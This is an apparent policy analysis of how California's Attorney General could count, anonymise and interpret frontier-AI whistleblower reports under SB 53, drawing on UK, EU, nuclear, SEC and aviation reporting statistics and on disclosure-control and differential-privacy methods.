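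Suppose people at frontier developers raise 40 serious concerns in a year. They take 22 only to their company and 5 only to federal or New York officials, which leaves 13 for California's Attorney General. Of those 13, four come from contractors or employees who aren't covered, two go to another agency before anyone assesses them, and two are still awaiting assessment in December. The annual report would count the remaining five, or one in eight of the original concerns. These figures are invented, but each exclusion follows from the law's wording or a plausible reading of it.

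The office can narrow the gap without a new law. The sentence that requires it to report on covered employees doesn't forbid it to report on others, so it could add a line for contractors and other staff. Legislators may also widen the covered group. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the expert recommendations the Governor released on 18 November 2026 include extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. If legislators do widen the group, the office should show the new groups separately for at least a few years, so that readers can still compare the original group's figures from year to year.

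### Classing an anonymous sender

The Attorney General has to count covered employees' reports, but an anonymous caller may give neither her name nor her job. Staff can't ask the company whether she works there without revealing that someone has complained.

An official could read the legal definition to the person making the report and ask whether she is an employee whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She only has to answer yes or no, without naming her team. If the report arrived in writing with no way to reply, staff would have to judge from its contents. Someone who describes the internal scoring of a biological-risk test probably works on risk, though a contractor might know the same details.

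The office also has to decide whether to count reports from senders it can't confirm are covered employees. Suppose it reviews 12 reports. Five senders give their names, and staff confirm that they are covered. Three anonymous senders say that they are covered, and the other four say nothing about their jobs. The office would publish a total of 5 if it counted only confirmed employees, 8 if it also accepted senders' own descriptions, and 12 if it counted every report.

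The strict approach is the worst of these because it would leave the most frightened employees out of the figures. The California Legislature directed that the Act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which supports a more generous approach. But the office doesn't know enough to count all 12 as covered employees. It makes most sense to publish 8 as the total and list the other 4 separately as reports from people of unknown status.

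Staff should not demand too much of a report's content when deciding whether to count it. The chapter protects an employee only if she has reasonable cause for her belief, so one could argue that a weak report wasn't made under the chapter and needn't count. But an office that applied this test would exclude the reports it found unconvincing, so nearly every report in the total would look well founded.

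### Reports, reporters and matters

Suppose the evaluator calls on 1 March about the missing tests and writes again in April with the location of a second set of logs. A colleague who doesn't know about her call reports the same missing tests in May. In June, a third employee reports them too and adds that an intruder copied the model's weights.

The office has received four reports from three people about two matters, the missing tests and the stolen weights. If it counted each concern every time someone raised it, the total would be five. An official could defend any of these numbers, and a newspaper could call any of them the number of whistleblower complaints.

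The law refers to "reports", so the main total should probably be a number of reports. But if the office counted every message, one whistleblower who wrote often could look like many people raising concerns. The evaluator's April letter continues her first report, so staff should add it to the same file. The colleague's report should count separately, because a second person noticing the problem independently makes it more credible. Under this rule, the office would publish three reports about two matters.

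Counting the people who report is less useful. It works when they give their names, but two anonymous calls may come from one person or two, and staff shouldn't try too hard to find out which. A code word like those the NRC uses would let an anonymous caller link her calls if she chose to.

The same matter can be counted in more than one year. If staff review the evaluator's report in 2027 and her colleague's in 2028, the missing tests will appear in both years' figures, and anyone who adds those figures together will count them twice. The office can prevent this by stating how many of each year's matters are new.

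### Concerns, outcomes and time taken

A useful breakdown by concern would follow the law and separate breaches of SB 53 from dangers that break no rule, with a third group for reports that allege both. The danger-only group matters for future legislation because a large one would mean employees are seeing risks that the current rules don't address. The office could also record whether the model was still in internal use, since companies must already state in their incident reports whether an incident was associated with internal use. Readers could then see whether employees and companies are worried about models at the same stage.

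The annual report needs more outcome categories than "upheld" and "dismissed". LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Staff might conclude that an employee was right about a serious danger but have no power to act on it. If they recorded the case as "no action", a legislator would probably assume that the employee was wrong. The office should report separately whether it confirmed the facts and whether it had the power to act on them.

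Figures on how long cases take can easily mislead if they cover only closed cases. Suppose the office closes four cases after 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, and a fifth has been open for 300. The median for closed cases is 35 days, which looks fast because it excludes the slowest case. The report can show the delay by adding one line with the age of the oldest open case.

The Attorney General probably doesn't have to count a complaint that is only about retaliation, such as an employee's complaint that her manager demoted her. The chapter protects reports about catastrophic dangers and about violations of SB 53's rules for developers, which are in the Business and Professions Code, but the ban on retaliation is in the Labor Code. The employee may also take her complaint to the Labor Commissioner or a court instead. Readers of the annual report would still want to know whether any of the people who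 made reports lost their jobs. The Attorney General's office could ask the Labor Commissioner for the number of retaliation complaints and print it on a separate line, with a warning that some employees go straight to court.

### British, European and nuclear statistics

Other authorities have dealt with many of these choices already.

| Model | What it counts | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
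| UK regulations of 2017 | Workers' disclosures that the authority reasonably believes qualify for protection and fall within its remit | How many led to further action; a summary of that action and of how disclosures affected the authority's work | Any standard list of outcomes or times |
| Article 27 of the EU Whistleblower Directive | Reports received by each member state's competent authorities | Investigations and proceedings, and their outcomes; estimated financial damage and money recovered, where known | Full coverage, because countries send only what they hold centrally |
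| NRC allegation statistics | Allegations, each of which may contain several concerns | Figures for individual plants; how many allegations staff substantiated | Allegations that workers raise only with their employer |

The UK's Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017 apply to most of the official bodies to which British workers can report with legal protection. Each body must publish its report within six months of the end of a reporting year that runs from April to March. A regulator counts a disclosure if it "reasonably believes" that the sender is a worker. It doesn't need proof, which solves much of California's problem with anonymous senders.

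The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms in the UK, has recently received roughly 1,100 reports a year. One report often contains several allegations, so the authority counts both reports and allegations. It also sorts outcomes by how much difference the information made: significant action against a firm, lesser action, information that helped the authority's wider work, or no sign of harm. California could copy the category for information that helped without leading to a case, because officials may learn from an employee's report which questions to ask every developer, even if they never investigate her company.

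Article 27 has the most ambitious reporting requirements, since they follow a report through to proceedings and money. Financial damage is a sensible measure for procurement fraud, but it is of little use for a dangerous model that a company withdrew in time. Member states have to send figures only if they are available at a central level, preferably in aggregated form. The European Commission's first implementation report, in July 2024, dealt mainly with how countries had written the directive into national law, so it offers little help to someone looking for a table to copy. The duty to send figures falls on member states rather than the Commission, so reports sent to the Commission's AI Office, the channel most relevant to frontier models, appear to be outside it.

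The NRC receives a few hundred allegations a year. For each plant, it publishes the number of allegations it received and the number it substantiated. When the agency looks for trends among workers at a plant, it groups anonymous allegations with those from current and former employees and contractors. Some anonymous allegations will come from people who never worked there, but including them all is probably wrong less often than leaving them all out. An AI regulator would find it much harder to publish such detailed figures without revealing who reported, because a reactor site usually has hundreds of workers who could have complained, while an AI company's biological-risk team may have six.

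The British rule on whose reports count is the best starting point for a first annual report on AI whistleblowing. It is also worth counting reports received separately from those substantiated, as the NRC does, and including investigations and their outcomes, as Europe does. California can leave out the financial figures.

### The separate report on incidents

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report on critical safety incidents. It goes to the same recipients as the Attorney General's report, under the same filing rules, so the two are easy to confuse. The California Legislature required the Office's report to cover incidents the Office has reviewed, and the Attorney General's to cover employees' reports the Attorney General has reviewed. If four employees describe one theft of model weights that injured someone, the Attorney General might count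 four and the Office of Emergency Services one.

The incident report should be easier to compile. Whoever reports an incident has to give the date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Staff can build a table directly from those fields, whereas callers to the Attorney General's hotline don't fill out such a form. The incident data may still be uneven in the first year. Early in the Act's life, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advised company lawyers that the official reporting system wasn't ready and that the office was offering only contact details.

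It is unclear what the first incident total will include. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of critical incidents, but CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the legal threshold is much higher. OpenAI has nonetheless reported about 80 losses of control to the state. If none of them hurt anyone or otherwise met the legal definition, a report limited to that definition would exclude them all, while one that counted every incident received would show at least 80. Listing voluntarily reported incidents separately would be clearer than either approach.

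This definition may soon change. In September 2026 Newsom asked for ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) now proposes wider incident reporting. CalMatters reports that the experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and it quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promising to put "full incident reporting" into law. Legislators don't return until 7 December, so the first report will almost certainly use the current definition.

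An employee can affect either total. If she tells the Office of Emergency Services about an incident through its public portal, staff may review it but don't have to, and the Attorney General won't count it unless she reports it there too. If she reports it to both, it can appear in both documents, so adding the two totals could count it twice. The offices could agree on a shared reference number for each incident and publish how many incidents appear in both documents. They could also publish how many incidents they learned of from an employee before the company reported them, which would be a better test of the whistleblower channel than its total.

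### A model first report

The table below uses invented figures to show what the Attorney General could publish for 2026. A real report might have to merge some of the smaller numbers to avoid identifying people.

| Line | Figure (invented) | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received from anyone at a frontier developer | 23 | 1 January to 31 December 2026; follow-up messages join the original report |
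| Not yet reviewed on 31 December | 5 | Oldest has waited 71 days |
| Reviewed | 18 | Staff have made an initial assessment or referred the report |
| From confirmed covered employees | 9 | Staff have checked the person's role |
| From probable covered employees | 4 | Anonymous; the sender's answers or the contents suggest a covered role |
| From others, or status unknown | 5 | Includes contractors; not part of the required total |
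| **Required total** | **13** | Confirmed and probable covered employees |
| Concern: breach of SB 53 only | 7 | As the employee described it |
| Concern: catastrophic danger only | 2 | As the employee described it |
| Concern: both | 4 | As the employee described it |
| Separate matters behind the 13 reports | 8 | Reports about the same event or practice count as one matter |
| Matters still open | 3 | Oldest has been open for 240 days |
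| Matters referred to another authority | 1 | The other authority now decides the outcome |
| Matters closed: confirmed, with legal action | 1 | Includes settlements |
| Matters closed: confirmed, but no power to act | 1 | A danger that broke no rule |
| Matters closed: not confirmed | 1 | Evidence contradicted the concern |
| Matters closed: not enough evidence | 1 | Staff could not decide either way |
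| Median time from receipt to review | 24 days | The 13 reports in the required total |
| Retaliation complaints | 2 | Labor Commissioner's figure; separate from all the lines above |

The Attorney General could truthfully say that the office had received 23 reports, reviewed 18, counted 13 or dealt with 8 matters. Readers who have the whole table can check the arithmetic. The 18 reviewed reports are the 9, 4 and 5 from the different kinds of sender, and the 8 matters are the 3 still open, the 1 referred and the 4 closed. Publishing only the 13 would probably satisfy the law, but nobody outside the office could tell that five more reports were waiting for review.

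Those five belong in the January 2028 report if staff review them during 2027. Without the update on earlier years, the three open matters might not appear again, because the law doesn't require the Attorney General to repeat them.

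## Keeping reporters unidentifiable in the published figures

The model first report contains no names, but a manager could still use it to guess a reporter's identity. It gives the age of the oldest open matter as 240 days on 31 December 2026, so the first report about that matter probably arrived on 5 May. A manager who remembers that one member of his team objected to a release that week would have a good idea of whom to suspect.

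Aggarwal (2025) notes in *Data De-Identification Guidelines (DDG)*, a template for California's health departments, that federal health-privacy rules treat every part of a date except the year as an identifier. The Attorney General's office could solve this problem by writing "more than six months". Small counts are harder to handle, because they are often what legislators most want to know.

### Few companies, and few people in each

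The risk of identification depends on how many people a figure could refer to. In its guidance for official statisticians, the UK's Government Analysis Function calls this number the population at risk.

LawAI's list of two frontier developers dates from January 2026, and outsiders can't reliably count them today because SB 53 creates no public register and doesn't require developers to publish how much computing they used. The exact number makes little difference here, because even if there were ten developers with 300 covered employees each, only 3,000 people could have made a report. Under Aggarwal's guidelines, any table based on a population below 20,000 needs a closer look, and California would need 67 developers of that size to reach that threshold.

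An employer also knows far more than an ordinary reader. It has calendars, access logs and performance reviews, and may already have learned from an investigator's questions that somebody reported it. The Government Analysis Function warns that a small published number can prompt someone to look for the person behind it.

An employer may also guess wrong and fire an engineer who has never contacted the state because she fits the figures. She might struggle to use Section 1107.1, because it protects covered employees from retaliation "for disclosing" information.

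### What the law keeps out of the report

California law forbids the Attorney General to include in the published figures any information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, a covered employee's confidentiality, public safety, or national security. The office must also leave out anything that another federal or state law prohibits.

The test is whether publication "would" compromise one of these interests, so a remote possibility of harm arguably does not justify leaving a figure out. The confidentiality limit mentions only covered employees. If the office chose to add a line for contractors and other staff, those workers would have to rely on general privacy law, such as California's Information Practices Act, which treats a person's employment history as personal information.

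The California Legislature justified exempting the employees' reports themselves from the Public Records Act by finding that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It didn't mention the risk to the people who wrote them.

The exemption covers "a covered employee report", but it is less clear whether it also covers a count that staff compile from those reports. If the annual report hides the figure for one developer and the office then gives that figure to a journalist who requests it, hiding it achieves nothing. The Government Analysis Function advises statisticians to protect answers to freedom-of-information requests in broadly the same way as other releases. The Attorney General's office should do the same, though it may need to rely on a different exemption.

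### Five reports about three developers

Suppose the office reviews five reports in a year. Four concern developer A, one concerns developer B and none concern developer C. The table shows the true counts and three ways to publish them.

| Developer | True count | Counts of 1 and 2 hidden | A second count hidden | Rounded to a multiple of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | Hidden | 3 |
| B | 1 | Hidden | Hidden | 0 |
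| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The office has to hide A's count as well as B's, because otherwise a reader could find B's count by subtracting A's 4 from the total of 5. Statisticians call this secondary or complementary suppression. Readers still know that A and B had five reports between them and, because the office prints true zeros, that each had at least one. That leaves four possible splits. The drawback is that the office hides a 4 that would have been fine to publish on its own.

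Readers can often work out a range for a hidden count, according to *Producing Safe Tables*, a manual for disclosure-control software. If the office follows the manual, it must hide more counts whenever that range is too narrow.

Explaining why a number is missing can also reveal it. If the office marks B as "under 3" and A as "hidden to protect another figure", B must be 1 or 2, and only two splits remain. In an example from Aggarwal, the labels reveal both hidden counts. The counts add up to 12, and the labels show that only one of them is below 11, so they must be 1 and 11. The office should therefore use one symbol for both kinds of hidden figure, although the same guidelines elsewhere recommend separate symbols.

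The office could also hide C's zero. Five reports can be divided among three developers in 21 ways, so readers would learn very little about any one developer, but the total would be the only number left in the table. With so few reports, a breakdown by developer isn't worth publishing.

Even then, insiders can work out more than the public can. If investigators have questioned A's executives about four separate reports, the executives can subtract those four from the total and infer that the remaining report concerned a competitor.

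A count of 4 may also be less safe than it looks, because one engineer could have sent all four reports about A. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of a hospital table in which all four admissions are of one patient. The office should therefore apply any minimum to the number of people reporting, and be more cautious when anonymous reports make that number uncertain.

### A category that six people know about

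Suppose the office drops the developers' names and sorts the five reports by concern instead. Four are about alleged missing or false safety disclosures, and one is about the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Only B has recently tested a model that raised this concern, and only six of its employees have seen the results.

If each of the three developers has 300 covered employees, a bare total of one report would leave 900 possible senders. Publishing the category as well would reduce that number to six. If B's manager is one of the six and didn't send the report himself, he has a one in five chance of guessing who did before checking any emails.

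The usual solution is to merge categories. The Government Analysis Function recommends this as a simple method that leaves the original counts intact, though readers lose detail. The model report counts two reports that concerned only a danger, four that concerned both a danger and a breach of SB 53, and seven that concerned only a breach. The office could combine the first two groups and publish them as six reports that mention a danger. It could also publish the matters it referred and those it closed as a single total of five.

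The merged version is much safer, but it hides the two most interesting facts from legislators: how many employees feared something that broke no rule, and that in one case staff confirmed a danger they had no power to act on.

### How small is too small

The British guidance treats counts of 1 and 2 as potentially unsafe for small populations. A count of 1 can expose an individual, and with a count of 2, each person may be able to identify the other. California's much stricter health guidelines call for closer review of any count below 11.

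*10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, a paper on minimum counts, finds no statistical case for the stricter minimum of ten. It traces the popularity of ten partly to an analysis, now lost, at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. That analysis suggested that the opportunities to uncover a number by subtraction fall very rapidly once the minimum rises above five or six. Ten therefore seemed very safe, and researchers accepted it.

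The choice of minimum greatly affects the model report, which has 18 counts. A minimum of 3 would hide seven of them. A minimum of 11 would leave only the 23 reports received, the 18 reviewed and the 13 in the required total. But subtracting these numbers from one another gives 5, 5 and 10, all below 11, so if the office applied the minimum strictly, it could publish only one of the three.

Aggarwal's guidelines don't automatically hide every small count. They score the risk, and a table that scores 12 or less can go out unaltered. The scoring is for health data, but a rough adaptation is possible if the AI workforce is treated like a town of 4,000 people or fewer:

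- a total of 5 for one year gets 7 points for the small count and 7 for the small population, minus 5 because there is no further breakdown and no count below 5, which makes 9;
- a breakdown by developer that includes a count of 1 loses that deduction, which makes 14.

So the guidelines would roughly support publishing the total but not the breakdown. But they call for always hiding counts below 11 for some groups, such as people involved with the justice system, because so much information about them is public. Whistleblowers arguably belong with these groups, since their employers know so much about them, and then even the total of 5 would be hidden. That seems excessive, because a statewide total gives a manager almost no help in identifying a reporter among thousands of people.

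### Ranges, pooled years and delay

With a range such as "0 to 2", readers can't tell whether nobody used a channel or two people did. Rounding can also hide reports. In the table above, it changes B's single report to a zero and the total to 6, and the figures no longer add up.

Percentages don't conceal small counts when there are few reports. If there are five, 20% means one. Aggarwal suggests replacing counts with whole percentages in some tables, but only if the total is at least 1,100, because readers can turn percentages of smaller totals back into small counts.

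Pooling years works better. SB 53 requires a report every year but not a full breakdown, so the office could publish a total each year and the full breakdown every third year. If the model report's figures repeated for three years, the danger-only group would grow from 2 to 6. But a legislator who wanted the breakdown for 2026 would have to wait until January 2029, and by then developers might have replaced every model the reports were about.

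The office could also delay publishing the details without pooling them. The Government Analysis Function notes that older data may be less identifying because the population changes, and employees of AI companies move between employers. But a company can keep its access logs for years, so a delay alone is weak protection against an employer that is still trying to identify the reporter.

### Comparing one publication with another

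Two annual reports can each be safe on its own but reveal a small number when read together. Suppose the first gives a total of five whistleblower reports for 2026. Only one arrives in 2027, so the second gives that year's total as "0 to 2", but it also lists six reports reviewed since the law took effect. Readers can subtract five from six to find that the 2027 total was one.

Overlapping periods cause the same problem. If the office publishes totals for 2026 to 2028 and then for 2027 to 2029, the difference between them is the 2029 count minus the 2026 count, so anyone who knows the 2026 count can work out the 2029 count. The office should use periods that don't overlap, and keep a log of every figure it has released, as the Government Analysis Function recommends.

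A company could also compare the Attorney General's report with the separate incident report from the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53's limits on the incident report don't mention employees' confidentiality. Suppose the incident report describes one theft of model weights that the Office learned about from a member of the public, and the Attorney General lists one employee report about stolen weights. The company already knows which theft this was and who knew about it, so comparing the two documents gives it good reason to think that one of those people told the state.

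Someone should therefore read both drafts together before either office publishes. The number of incidents the offices first heard about from an employee will probably be very small, so if they publish it, they should combine several years into one figure.

### Adding random noise

The office could change the counts slightly at random instead of hiding them. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to do this that limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully.

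For a count, the office would add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors less likely than small ones. GovTech Singapore's *Applying Differential Privacy* gives the formula for the size of the noise:

scale = sensitivity / ε

Sensitivity is the most that one person can change the count, which is 1 if each employee can add only one report. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection by adding more noise. If sensitivity and epsilon are both 1, the scale is 1. The standard deviation of a Laplace distribution is √2 times its scale, so here it is about 1.4. If one employee could add two reports, the scale and the standard deviation would both double.

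If the true count were 5 and the office rounded the noisy result to a whole number, it would publish exactly 5 about 39% of the time and be off by two or more about 22% of the time. A true count of 1 would come out as zero or less about 30% of the time, and a true count of zero would come out as 1 or more equally often.

In return, employees get a precise guarantee. With ε at 1, any published number is at most about 2.7 times as likely if a particular employee reported as if she hadn't. Suppose her manager thinks there is a one in six chance that she did, and that her decision was independent of her colleagues'. The noisy count could raise his estimate to about 35% at most. He might still identify her from other evidence, and every additional noisy figure based on her report would weaken the guarantee.

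NIST explains that this method works extremely well for large groups but becomes less accurate as they shrink, and that for a group of one, the noise is as large as the count. A standard deviation of 1.4 would hardly matter for the Financial Conduct Authority, which receives about 1,100 reports a year, but it is 28% of a count of 5. A legislator who saw a 3 one year and a 6 the next might think reports had doubled when the true number was 5 both times. California would do better to publish an exact total with fewer details.

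### A report too empty to use

Officials who try to guard against every possible comparison could end up publishing almost nothing. Guidance from the Government Analysis Function gives the example of a small table of benefit claimants, where protecting a few zeros and ones requires hiding 9 of the 12 inner figures. The guidance describes the result as safe but containing little useful information.

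SB 53's exemptions make this outcome more likely. Almost any detail about a dangerous model relates in some way to public safety, and a developer will probably call its test methods trade secrets. A statewide total is much less likely to compromise the interests the exemptions protect. The office should therefore publish the exact total every year, even if it is 0, 1 or 2, and use the exemptions only for details.

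The Attorney General's office doesn't need outside approval for what it leaves out. When developers redact a document that SB 53 requires them to publish, they have to describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years, but the Attorney General has no such duty.

The office could follow the same rule voluntarily. For example, it could state that it withheld six figures to protect employees and one to protect cybersecurity, without marking which was which. Readers would then know how many figures were missing, and a sudden increase would give legislators a reason to ask questions.

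Checking the answers would require access to the confidential reports, which the Attorney General may send to the Legislature but doesn't have to. California's State Auditor may be better placed to check the answers, because the Auditor can examine state agencies' confidential records and an audit wouldn't require sharing the reports with legislators.

A statistician should also check the figures before publication. Under Aggarwal's guidelines, a qualified expert documents why the risk of identification is very small, and departments can then add a legal review. If the Attorney General's office let its lawyers alone decide what to publish, they would probably withhold too much, because they would get the blame for exposing a whistleblower but hardly any for publishing an uninformative table.

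If the published total is zero but an official has told an employee that he reviewed her report during that period, she knows that something is wrong. She may have to give up her anonymity to prove it.

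## Interpreting a high, low or zero count

A legislator who sees two employee reports in one annual report and four in the next may conclude that AI companies have become more dangerous. But the number of reports depends both on how many situations are worth reporting and on how often employees report them:

expected reports = situations worth reporting × reporting rate

Suppose frontier developers have 20 such situations in 2027, and employees report 10% of them to the Attorney General. The office should expect two reports. In 2028 there are only 10 situations, but the reporting rate rises to 40% because more employees have heard of the hotline and trust it. The office should then expect four reports, double the 2027 count, even though the danger has halved.

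The legislator sees only the left side of the equation. To infer a change in danger, she must assume that the reporting rate stayed about the same, which is unlikely in the channel's first few years. For example, California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the Attorney General's public appeal for information may have raised the rate in late 2026 without any change in the models. The rate here also covers every step between a concern and the published total, so anything California leaves out of its count lowers the rate.

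The rate depends on how many employees know of a danger as well as how brave they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 10% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If six people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If only two know, it is 19%. A company that cut the number of staff who see its test results from six to two could more than halve the expected number of reported dangers without threatening anyone, and in the annual report this would look the same as an improvement in safety.

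### Chance in small numbers

Even if neither the danger nor the reporting rate changes, the count will vary from year to year. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events happen in a period when the long-run average is known. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k reports is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

In the example above, the averages are two and four, but the actual counts could easily be three and three. A bit more than a quarter of the time, the second year's count would be no higher than the first year's.

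For a count of zero, the formula reduces to e^(−λ). If the average is three reports a year, the chance of a year with none is about 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a count of zero is compatible with an average of up to about three. Three reports correspond to 30 situations if 10% of situations are reported, and to 300 if 1% are.

The calculation shows only that a zero would not be very surprising if there had been 30 situations. It does not show a 95% probability that there were fewer than 30. To calculate that probability, a reader would need an estimate, made before seeing the count, of how many situations were likely.

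The table gives the same kind of range for counts of 4 and 9.

| Published count | Compatible average | Situations at a 10% reporting rate | Situations at a 40% reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 3 | Up to 30 | Up to 7 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 11 to 102 | 3 to 26 |
| 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 41 to 171 | 10 to 43 |

A rise from 4 reports one year to 9 the next is weak evidence of change, even though the count more than doubled. If the average had stayed the same, each of the 13 reports would have been equally likely to arrive in either year, like 13 tosses of a coin. The probability of at least nine heads is about 13%. Since an equally large fall would have looked just as striking, the two-sided p-value is twice that, about 0.27. Starting from 4, the count would have to reach 13 before the p-value fell below the conventional 0.05.

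The test is also bad at detecting real changes when counts are this small. If the average really doubled from four to eight, the test would miss it most of the time, so a legislator shouldn't take a high p-value as proof that nothing changed.

### Linked reports and linked silence

These calculations assume that reports arrive independently, that the average is constant within each year, and that each situation produces at most one report. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI companies, where a few colleagues often know about the same test.

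Suppose every reported situation produces three reports, each from a different person. An average of three reports a year then reflects an average of one reported situation, and the probability of a year with no reports rises from 5% to 37%. A rise from 4 to 9 reports would also mean even less than if each report concerned a separate situation, because five more people might have written about a single release. Counting separate matters instead of reports mostly solves this problem.

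A year without reports is much more likely when employees stay silent for the same reason. If 30 situations arise in a year and each independently has a 10% chance of being reported, the probability of no reports is about 4%. Now suppose that the reporting rate is zero if a company has just dismissed a well-known whistleblower and 20% otherwise, and that both cases are equally likely. The average rate is still 10%, but the probability of no reports rises to slightly above 50%, because one dismissal can silence everyone.

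The number of reportable situations and the number of reports per situation may also be linked. Managers who ignore safety results may be the same ones who frighten their staff. If so, employees at the companies with the most to report would send the fewest reports per situation, and a low count would be least reassuring at those companies.

### Evidence from two million internal reports

The best large study of this question concerns reports made inside companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from a vendor of reporting systems. They described how managers reviewed the reports and how long the reviews took, and examined which companies had the most actively used systems, meaning those that received more reports with more information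 in each.

One study found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In its 2018 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years. The difference in lawsuits is modest, since one standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if every report were a sign of trouble.

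Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that more reports do not necessarily indicate more problems. That conclusion is well supported. Their further claim, that more reports instead indicate an effort by management to get ahead of problems, is less well supported because companies were not randomly assigned to encourage reporting. According to an article on the study reposted by the vendor NAVEX, companies that used their systems more were also typically more profitable and older. A well-run company might both welcome complaints and avoid lawsuits, without the complaints preventing any. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, because some misconduct never reaches a court.

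The finding probably doesn't carry over to the Attorney General's total, and might even reverse there. An employee who gets a good answer from her company has less reason to call the state. Many internal reports may therefore be a good sign about a company, while many external ones may mean its internal channel has failed. The reports in the study also dealt with matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, which managers have far more practice handling than an unexpected result from a dangerous-capability test.

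The researchers also met compliance officers whose executives had set a goal of zero reports. The article points out that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling its employees about the reporting system or by making them uncomfortable using it. It cites a 2014 law firm survey in which nearly 30% of managers reported that their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. A legislator who praised AI companies for a zero in California's annual report would be giving them the same goal.

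Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* says that too many reports could mean excessive misconduct, while too few could mean that employees think reporting is futile. It also says the study clears up some of this ambiguity. That is fair for a comparison of many companies over several years, but the study is much less helpful for interpreting one state's total for one year.

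### Two people and 12,000 tips

Large counts can mislead too. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of about 27,000 whistleblower tips, of which two individuals sent about 12,000. The same two sent over 14,000 of the nearly 25,000 tips the year before (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024).

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
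| All tips | Nearly 25,000 | About 27,000 | Up about 8% |
| From the two individuals | Over 14,000 | About 12,000 | Down at least 14% |
| From everyone else | Under 11,000 | About 15,000 | Up by roughly a third |

The headline total therefore doesn't show most of the increase in tips from other people. Chance explains almost none of this, because random variation in a count of 27,000 is normally only a few hundred. Poisson variation matters less as a count grows, but who is reporting and why can still distort a large count.

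Outten & Golden, an American law firm, used the 27,000 tips to argue that an agency with a lean enforcement staff must do more with less. The count is reasonably good evidence of workload, since staff have to deal with each tip whoever sent it, but it would be poor evidence of how much securities fraud there is.

The two senders may also have distorted the breakdown by subject. The SEC lists market manipulation first, with 28% of tips, and fraudulent offerings second, with 27%. Whistleblowers choose these categories themselves, so if the percentages include all 27,000 tips, the two senders' choices may have determined which category came first.

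Readers also can't judge the tips by how much the SEC pays for them. The agency awards 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. It awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 and just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. Many of those people will have sent their tips in earlier years.

California's count is so small that one person could change it substantially. If an engineer sent six reports about different matters, staff would have no reason to merge them, and a total of five would become eleven. The Attorney General's office could then add that one person sent a large share of the reports, as long as this didn't help the engineer's employer identify her.

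### What aviation reports are good for

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of an accident in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn the other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

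An annual report on such warnings before the crash might have shown a count of one. A legislator could reasonably have found that count reassuring, but an official who had read the warning itself could have had the approach instructions corrected.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so that pilots don't have to report to the agency that punishes them. The system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. Even so, the FAA warns that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some people have never heard of the system, and motivation to report varies considerably between groups in aviation. People may also be more likely to report incidents that seem severe.

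In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and mechanics filed 260. This does not show that problems in the air are 18 times as common as problems in maintenance, because pilots have an extra reason to report. The FAA gives limited immunity from enforcement to people who report within 10 days. If the FAA changed how strictly it punished pilots, they could file more or fewer reports even if flying stayed just as safe. AI employees have no such incentive, but comparing the number of reports from safety researchers and security engineers might still mislead, for example if one group falls more clearly within the definition of a covered employee.

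A count made by searching the public database also leaves out most reports, because less than 20% of those submitted enter it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify the reports.

The FAA does recommend using the reports to identify hazards and the precursors of accidents, and NASA uses them this way. Its analysts read each report and alert the responsible organisation when one describes a danger that needs attention. In February 2026 they received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The value of California's channel will likewise depend on whether officials notice an important report when it arrives, and a count of reports can't show whether they do.

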